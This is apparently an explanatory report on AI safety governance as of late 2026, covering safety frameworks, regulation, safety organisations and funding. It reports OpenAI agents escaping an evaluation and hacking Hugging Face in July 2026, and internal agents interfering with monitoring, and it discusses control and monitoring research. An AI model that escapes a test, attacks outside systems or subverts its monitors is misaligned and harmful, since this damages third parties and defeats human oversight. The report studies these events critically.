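1. Anthropic tests the model. The framework then in force had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross it. However, it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.
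2. Anthropic writes the argument. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. Since the result was so close, it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do when it released the previous model.
3. Two people at Anthropic decide whether the argument is good enough. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy. They also decide whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, find out afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when the argument depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky.
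4. Lawmakers decide that the company must have a framework at all. A regulator or attorney general can then act if it has none or, in some places, if it does not follow the one it has.

Governments become involved at the last step, after the developer has chosen the threshold, run the tests, written the argument and approved it. Outside experts may comment, and Anthropic's policy requires an external review in some circumstances, but the reviewers cannot block a release.

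### Anthropic's pause commitment

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic rewrote the framework. The old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stronger safeguards are now only recommendations.

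Anthropic's main argument is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this had not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

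In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave a technical reason. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and competitors to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A threshold is much less useful in a policy if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

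Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the pause had always been conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version went further, allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own frameworks in response. But on balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

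Their defence is reasonable for the pause but less convincing for the threshold that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached. Version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It also removed the requirement for an affirmative case. Whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job was a difficult and important question on 10 February, but much less depended on it by the end of the month. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, even when no model has reached the new threshold. These reports cover sabotage and explain why the company decided to proceed.

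Anthropic has kept part of its commitment to pause. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic loses that lead. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the new research threshold, a decision it again made itself, based on what it expected from future models.

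### What the EU, California and New York require

Governments have begun to make frameworks compulsory. Anthropic's post cites the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act as examples. All three drew on the voluntary policies companies had already written.

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 is a statute, and its main duties fall on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

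| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Open for signature since 2025; the European Commission gained powers to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Loss of control | One of four risks that every signatory must assess | Included in the definition of catastrophic risk, where a model evades its developer's or user's control | Largely follows SB 53 |
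| Oversight | Developers must consider a model's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of risk | The framework must deal with models that get round oversight mechanisms | Largely follows SB 53 |
| Internal deployment | Risk assessment starts during development, but the main report is due when a model goes on the market | The framework must cover internal use, and the state receives regular summaries of the risk assessments, by default every three months | Largely follows SB 53 |
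| Time limit for reporting incidents | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach; other limits for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

The EU Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. SB 53 sets a higher bar, counting a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that evaded its developer's control and corrupted one company's billing records would probably not meet that threshold.

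The EU Code comes closest to the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic has signed it, so a version of its old promise still applies in Europe. However, signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither the Code nor the two state laws prescribe a control protocol or a minimum score on a control evaluation.

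Anthropic's pause commitment was outside this system anyway. The company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

The law most needs researchers' help with internal deployment. Developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside supervision, and increasingly rely on them to build and check later models. Bengio and colleagues write that regulatory grey areas and a lack of outside awareness make the risks hard to manage. California asks for summaries of those risks, but researchers still need to develop basic measures, such as how research effort divides between people and AI systems, how often those systems try to subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. Until researchers agree on such measures, summaries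 from different companies may be impossible to compare.

Anthropic's own policy is more specific here than the laws. The policy requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of any model it has already publicly analysed. Its Risk Reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund think the content of these reports is broadly similar to what California and the EU already expect, but Anthropic publishes them.

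### The declarations of late 2026

Political leaders made several statements about AI in November 2026, mostly in much broader terms. On 30 November, Andy Burnham set out four guardrails that he wants countries to adopt as a "Manchester Compact". Britain will pursue the compact while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It is still a proposal and does not specify which systems need human oversight or what oversight would be adequate.

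Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

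The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more concrete. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) says the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

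None of these declarations sets a technical requirement. The Paris Call at least names two things that companies should do, but not in a way that lets an engineer tell whether a system complies. By contrast, it is possible to check whether a company met California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident.

Broad language may still be useful at this stage, because governments usually agree on a principle before they agree on the details. The military statement illustrates two problems they would face at the next stage. First, neither country can easily check whether a person took part in the other's decisions. Technical AI governance has made some progress on verification. Bengio and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could one day let countries prove that they are keeping an agreement without revealing secrets, although the proposals so far mostly concern what computation a chip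 has run. Second, a person who approves every suggestion in two seconds has arguably not taken part at all. This resembles the central problem of scalable oversight, because it depends on whether the person can judge the advice.

### After the July 2026 incident

After OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah put questions to the British government. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further by opening an investigation and, on 16 November, suing OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what he describes as the company's poor security practices.

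*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

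SB 53 may not fit the incident very well. It requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring that out, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face started in a test and spread outside it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. Public nuisance law has no such list, which gives the state more room to argue its case but makes it harder for the company to know what it has to do.

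OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards. It had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

The lawsuit uses OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's report that agents it used internally had been able to interfere with its monitoring, and a research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Findings about oversight have therefore reached a court without passing through a safety case or a framework. This could discourage other developers from publishing such findings, especially if their lawyers expect them to be cited in a complaint. But Bonta also accuses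 OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would carry a legal risk too.

If the state wins, the judge will have to decide which safeguards are sufficient for an agent that may try to get around them. Control researchers have not yet settled that question.

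## Which organisations work in each area?

Most specialists in AI control work for a small number of companies, charities and public institutes, and they often move between them. Some of the charities' biggest donors have also invested heavily in AI. A judge who had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough would therefore find few advisers who understand AI control and do not depend on OpenAI.

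Many of these organisations work in several areas. The UK's AI Security Institute studies debate, tests new models and advises ministers. Governance specialists deal directly with developers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, aims to help decision-makers prepare for advanced AI. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input, some from AI companies writing their own safety policies.

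The table shows which organisations work in each area as of December 2026, with an example of each organisation's work. The five areas are scalable oversight, control, security (which includes containment), evaluation and governance.

| Organisation | Type | Main areas | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | All five | Ran teams of Claude agents on problems in alignment (August 2026) |
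| Google DeepMind | Developer | All five | Built a prototype system to monitor its own coding agents (2026) |
| OpenAI | Developer | All five | Monitors its internal coding agents, partly by reading their written reasoning (2026) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Developer | Not public | Has published almost nothing about its research since it opened in 2024 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Control | Co-hosted the second ControlConf (April 2026) |
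| Luthien | Non-profit | Control | Develops control tools (2025) |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | Control, evaluation | Co-hosted the second ControlConf (April 2026) |
| LawZero | Non-profit | Oversight, control | Is developing an AI system without goals of its own that could check what agents do (since June 2025) |
| METR | Non-profit | Evaluation, control | Assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic (November 2026) |
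| Apollo Research | Independent evaluator | Evaluation, control | Worked with OpenAI on tests for scheming (September 2025) |
| GovAI | Non-profit | Governance | Analysed Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment (2026) |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Non-profit | Governance | Published a guide to governing AI agents (April 2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | All five | Analysed why alignment research is hard to automate (2026) |
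| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Evaluation, security, governance | Tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (September 2025) |
| European AI Office | Government | Governance | Helps to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models (since August 2026) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Evaluation, governance | Wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI (July 2025) |
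| Concordia AI | Social enterprise in Beijing | Evaluation, governance | Co-wrote the same framework (July 2025) |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | University | Oversight | Studies how AI systems can learn what people want (since 2016) |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | University | Governance | Studies the security effects of new technologies, including AI |
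| Coefficient Giving | Funder | Several | Funds Redwood Research (2026) |

Containment is rarely treated as a speciality. The people who restrict an agent's access to files and networks are mostly security engineers. A company that hired them to build sandboxes for its coding agents would probably not call them safety researchers, so any list of safety organisations will leave out most of this work.

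Safe Superintelligence is hard to classify because it discloses so little. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company with the single stated goal of building a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by 2025, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that money pays for safety research and how much for capabilities research, or whether the company separates the two.

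In China, much of the research takes place at universities. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Two months are not enough to establish a trend, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. EconoTimes also found no figures on how much money reaches independent researchers.

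### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed public estimate of how many people work on AI safety in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

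The method was simple:

1. McAleese looked for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports.
2. He visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. Many non-technical organisations also work on other subjects, so there he guessed what share of the staff dealt with AI safety.
3. He gave each organisation a founding year and one category.
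4. He added up the staff of the organisations active in each year and fitted a curve to the totals. For technical staff, the curve rises by 21% a year.

The following breakdown totals the entries for the 67 technical organisations still active in 2025. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, LLM stands for large language model, and RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Category | FTEs | Largest entries |
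|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| LLM safety | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| RL safety | 29 | David Krueger's research group (15) |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research (10), Luthien (1) |
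| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's research group (8) |
| Nine smaller categories | 38 | |
| Total | 604 | |

AI control accounts for less than 2% of the total. Scalable oversight has no category of its own, and McAleese mentions it only as one of the subjects in the miscellaneous group.

The number of people who worked on control is probably several times the 11 counted. Each organisation has only one label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 50 at the AI Security Institute as evaluators, although both organisations had teams dedicated to control by 2025.

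Papers on scalable oversight greatly outnumber papers on control at the main machine learning conferences, partly because control researchers often publish reports and blog posts instead. A list of organisations, however, misses oversight researchers because almost none of them work at a place devoted to oversight.

Readers of the post said that some of its counts were too low and others too high. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed. The same reader pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and that the list leaves out many Chinese groups. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought its entry of 25 was too high, because only perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance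 of very advanced AI.

The figures for company teams are especially uncertain. McAleese's list includes governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, which wrote the first frontier safety framework. It also omits Safe Superintelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and IAPS. Government figures may also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, twice the number on the list, though some may have joined after the list was compiled or have since left.

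The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese's list has only one headcount for each organisation, so the yearly curve appears to give every organisation its 2025 size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, would have had 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it was a new start-up.

Another problem with the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical staff is that part of it probably comes from McAleese searching more widely the second time. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 300 of the people on the 2025 list, three times the original 2022 estimate for the entire field, though some of them have certainly hired since.

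A comparison with capabilities research would be useful, but capabilities researchers are no easier to count. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* points out that existing measures often combine a broad set of AI-related jobs that require different skills. The same total could include someone who builds a new training method and someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site.

MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, may produce a better count of the safety field. In spring 2026 it paid for a survey of the field's organisations, staff and annual spending, and it expected to publish a report later that year. Some of the difficulties in counting will remain, because a few people hold posts at several organisations and some charities spend only part of their budget on AI.

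### Safety teams inside the developers

Frontier developers have separate jobs for studying a safety technique and for putting it into a product, according to interviews MATS Research held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make the billing agent report its doubts about its own code. Someone else has to add this to the company's production model without making the model worse at following instructions or programming. In practice, that second person decides how much of an alignment tax the company will accept.

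Developers usually fill the production jobs with engineers who already know their systems, according to MATS Research. A graduate who wants to reduce risk is therefore more likely to start in research, further from product decisions. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews rather than measurements, and it has a stake in the subject because it trains people for these jobs.

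OpenAI's Superalignment team, the best-known safety team at any developer, lasted less than a year. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with Sutskever and Jan Leike as its leaders. The company gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by that date. The team's plan relied on scalable oversight, and it hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself.

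The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power secured "up to then". Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and would have 1,000 by 2027. The team's 20 units would fall from a fifth of the total to a fiftieth. A fast-growing company can keep such a promise while safety research receives a shrinking share of its resources.

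OpenAI may not have kept even the smaller promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that it had never received anything close to a fifth. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but their account agrees with Leike's.

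Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar work, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Research on weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of a paper the team published in December 2023, also continued after the team ended. Anthropic later gave the problem to its teams of Claude agents.

OpenAI has since closed two more teams with related purposes. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. The other team was Mission Alignment, a small group that OpenAI had set up in September 2024 to promote its stated mission inside and outside the company. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

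OpenAI continued to do safety research after these closures, including the 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues. Spreading safety researchers across a company can help if it brings them closer to the people who build the product. But Superalignment had its own leaders, a four-year plan and a claim on a known amount of computing power. Without these, a safety team has to compete with every other project for chips, and people outside the company cannot tell how often it fails to get them.

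California can now take action against a developer that ignores its published frontier safety framework, but nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable way to make the company give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

### Who pays for research outside the companies?

Redwood Research shows how much a single funder can matter. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has recommended about $25 million in grants to Redwood. It recommended four grants worth $9.42 million in total in 2021. In August 2022, it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, and a later grant added $5.3 million.

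All of these grants were for general support, and the funder described Redwood as an alignment organisation. None was specifically for AI control, which had no name until Redwood published its paper in December 2023. General support let Redwood's researchers change direction when they thought they had found a better question, whereas a charity that paid only for specified projects might have required them to finish their earlier work on alignment.

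Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, still supports Redwood. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood. Redwood is the most obvious source of independent advice on control for anyone judging the incident, but it has already worked on it at OpenAI's request.

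Some of these groups are now limited more by hiring than by money. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, puts METR's staff at 35, barely more than the 31 FTEs McAleese listed in 2025, and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. At that salary, $36 million would pay about 70 people for a year, seven times as many as McAleese listed at Redwood.

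The interviews by MATS Research suggest that this is because many junior researchers want to enter the field but there are too few senior ones to supervise them. An organisation that hires too quickly risks lowering the quality of its work. Interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, which would leave fewer people gaining the experience needed for senior roles.

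Coefficient Giving has responded by looking for people to start new organisations. Its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". New organisations could fill gaps, but their founders will often be experienced people whom existing groups need as supervisors. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American charity directed by Dan Hendrycks, tries to bring more people into the field. Its *Field Building Projects* offers workshops, competitions and fellowships, and CAIS runs a computing cluster for outside researchers.

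Governments and developers sometimes pay for research together. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By the end of the first round, the institute and its partners had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

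Anthropic and Amazon Web Services supported the fund from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI said it had contributed $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total. The other funders include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as several charities. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. One of its managers said these would let researchers run control experiments.

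A pooled fund gives researchers some protection because no developer can cancel a grant on its own. The advisory board has closer ties to the industry. At launch, it included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a professor who also sits on OpenAI's board. It would be difficult to find advisers with the right knowledge but without such ties. The organisers also appointed some people further from the industry, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar.

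The Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar round in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. A university group that used a first-round grant to hire two researchers may therefore need to find its next grant elsewhere.

Some developers give help that is useful only on their own platforms. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. One suggested topic, a question about differential progress, is whether training can improve a model's defensive cybersecurity skills much more than its offensive ones. A small academic team might not be able to afford these experiments without the credits. The company also benefits, because the researchers learn to use its service and may make its models safer to release.

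Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan stresses that this is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own.

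The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If the pledge covers 5% of the company, it would be worth nearly $90 billion at that price. A thousandth of that would be more than twice the first round of the Alignment Project, though most of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI.

Such donations would tie safety research more closely to the companies it examines. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI developers increasingly depends on how much they are worth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), the grantmaker Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading developers lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that, besides the OpenAI Foundation and the developers' employees, major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early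 in Anthropic, and Moskovitz has provided most of Coefficient Giving's money.

Chen collected comments from about five people. One had asked Claude for the probability of such a crash and was told 10%, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had slowed. That is only partly reassuring, because companies would still be using the agents they already had, and somebody would need to check them.

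Another worry is that a donor who owns part of Anthropic gains when its share price rises, and may also pay the people who assess its safeguards. This does not show that any donor has influenced a result, and people who invested because they care about safety may especially want honest assessments. But outsiders cannot verify donors' motives. Public money would help, as long as it did not come from a fund that developers also pay into.

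### How closed are these groups?

AI safety organisations mostly hire people they know or who come recommended by someone they trust. MATS Research found in its interviews that such references counted for more than credentials, job interviews or publications. This is understandable when an organisation has few supervisors and a bad hire would do serious damage, but capable engineers who have never met anyone in the field find it harder to get in as a result.

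Governance employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates do not understand how government works, and that people learn this mainly by working in it. A control researcher who wants to advise a regulator may therefore have to learn almost a second profession. GovAI runs fellowships partly to help people gain this knowledge. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from a variety of professions who spent June to August on supervised research projects.

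Several researchers have moved between these organisations. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving invented debate with colleagues at OpenAI and became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original papers on scalable oversight, debate and amplification, now runs Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith wrote about automating alignment research while working for Open Philanthropy, then moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but said that he spoke only for himself.

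Researchers who move between organisations spread knowledge quickly. A government institute could hardly test frontier models without people who had worked on them. But because of these moves, a researcher assessing a developer may be assessing former colleagues or a possible future employer.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community maintains itself through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the field's foundations include ideas from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources, and concern about the distant future and human extinction. In their account, the activities reinforce each other. A student might get career advice on a forum, enter a prize competition, and then join an organisation,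 all supported by the same donors.

This is a plausible description of the field's older core, and much of the funding history fits it. The community's claims about risk could still be right, even if the community is closed. The description has become less complete, because most of the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences now come from researchers with no visible connection to the dedicated safety organisations or their funders. Control may be an exception, because so much of the research still takes place at Redwood and a few partners.

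Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured a different division by looking at how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one group. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two groups, so a few people leaving could cut off most of the contact.

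How striking the 80% figure is depends on the sizes of the groups. If a share s of the researchers belonged to safety and everyone chose co-authors at random, the proportion of pairs within one group would be

s² + (1 − s)².

With two equal groups, this gives 50%, far below what Roytburg and Miller found. If one group had four-fifths of the researchers, it would give 68%, and the observed separation would look less striking. The finding that so few papers connect the groups is more informative, though some concentration is normal in any co-author network.

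This gap affects safety research's links with governance more than its links with capabilities research. Regulators have to deal with bias and privacy as well as misaligned agents, and they may get advice from two groups of experts who rarely work together. The same method would probably show much more overlap between safety and capabilities researchers, because many of them work for the same companies and train the same models.

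## How do AI companies and outside researchers share the work?

Until mid-2024, the leading developers published a good deal about training models on human feedback and nothing about AI control. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the category that fit best. They also tentatively predicted which areas the companies would work on more over the next few years.

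| Category | Papers | Prediction for company research |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No sharp fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability (how a model works inside) | 19 | No sharp fall |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | No sharp fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No sharp fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
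| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Little increase |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little increase |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little increase |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Some increase |

The category "enhancing human feedback" is wider than scalable oversight. It includes debate and amplification, but also RLHF and methods in which one model rates another's answers against written principles. So the 31 papers don't show how much research the companies were doing on overseeing work that people can't easily check.

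The count of zero control papers is weaker evidence that the companies neglected control than it seems. Redwood Research published the first control paper in December 2023, only seven months before the count ended, and Delaney and colleagues knew of no other paper that used the idea explicitly. Redwood's paper did not qualify, because the count included only papers that one of the three companies published or whose first author worked at one of them. Some of the companies' work on using models to check other models was technically similar, but nobody had presented it as a defence against a hostile model.

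All three companies now work on control. Anthropic had a dedicated team by 2025, and by 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents and Google DeepMind had built a prototype to do the same. The 2024 count dates from before developers had many agents to control.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. A company can spend months building a monitor and publish nothing, and a paper that took two people two weeks counts as much as one that took twenty people a year. Delaney and colleagues also left out research that companies shared in other forms, such as blog posts, where much of the work on control appears. Their search missed some DeepMind research on how AI agents cooperate, partly because titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms.

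*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted research posts on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The database it used for the other companies contained no Anthropic papers, so relying on that database would have made it look as if Anthropic did no research.

### What a company gains from safety research

Because so much research stays unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of safety research. They considered three incentives: a better reputation with customers and recruits, help complying with regulation, and more useful products. They left out the values of staff and leaders because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research, or whether they would last as the financial stakes grew.

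RLHF makes a company's chatbot less likely to insult a customer, helps keep illegal content out of its answers, and makes it much better at working out what the user wants. Debate and amplification offered little of this in 2024 because they were years from use. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to concentrate on methods that would benefit them soon. That prediction has been fairly accurate, since debate and similar methods still have no known use in production.

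In 2024, control research offered AI companies little benefit to their reputation, regulatory compliance or products. Few people outside the field would notice the research, and a company might not want publicity for a safeguard based on the assumption that its own models have bad intentions. Delaney and colleagues knew of no regulation that concerned control. Control would not improve a product either, except by making it feasible to deploy a model that was otherwise too risky. Delaney and colleagues still expected companies to do more work on control if outside researchers could show that it was promising.

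Companies did do more, and all three incentives have grown stronger. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both mention models that evade oversight. Developers now have valuable agents they would like to use more widely. And since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, admitting that its models might misbehave is probably less embarrassing for a company than having no plan for misbehavior.

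It is hard to say how much credit Redwood and other outsiders deserve. Their experiments came first and gave companies a way to think about the problem, but a company that lets thousands of agents edit its code would probably have wanted to monitor them anyway. The prediction was also conditional and rather loose, so it would have been hard to prove wrong.

Delaney and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about multi-agent safety. They thought companies had weak reasons to study it, partly because nobody would know whom to blame when systems from several developers interacted badly. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear whom to blame. METR, the independent evaluator, investigated how the agents had collaborated. Delaney and colleagues' argument may still apply to failures involving several companies' agents.

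The study's practical lesson for funders is to look for useful research that companies have little reason to do. In 2024, control seemed to fit that description. A charity that funds control today has to ask which parts of it companies are still likely to neglect, since developers will pay for monitors that let them use more agents but have less reason to pay for someone to show that those monitors don't work.

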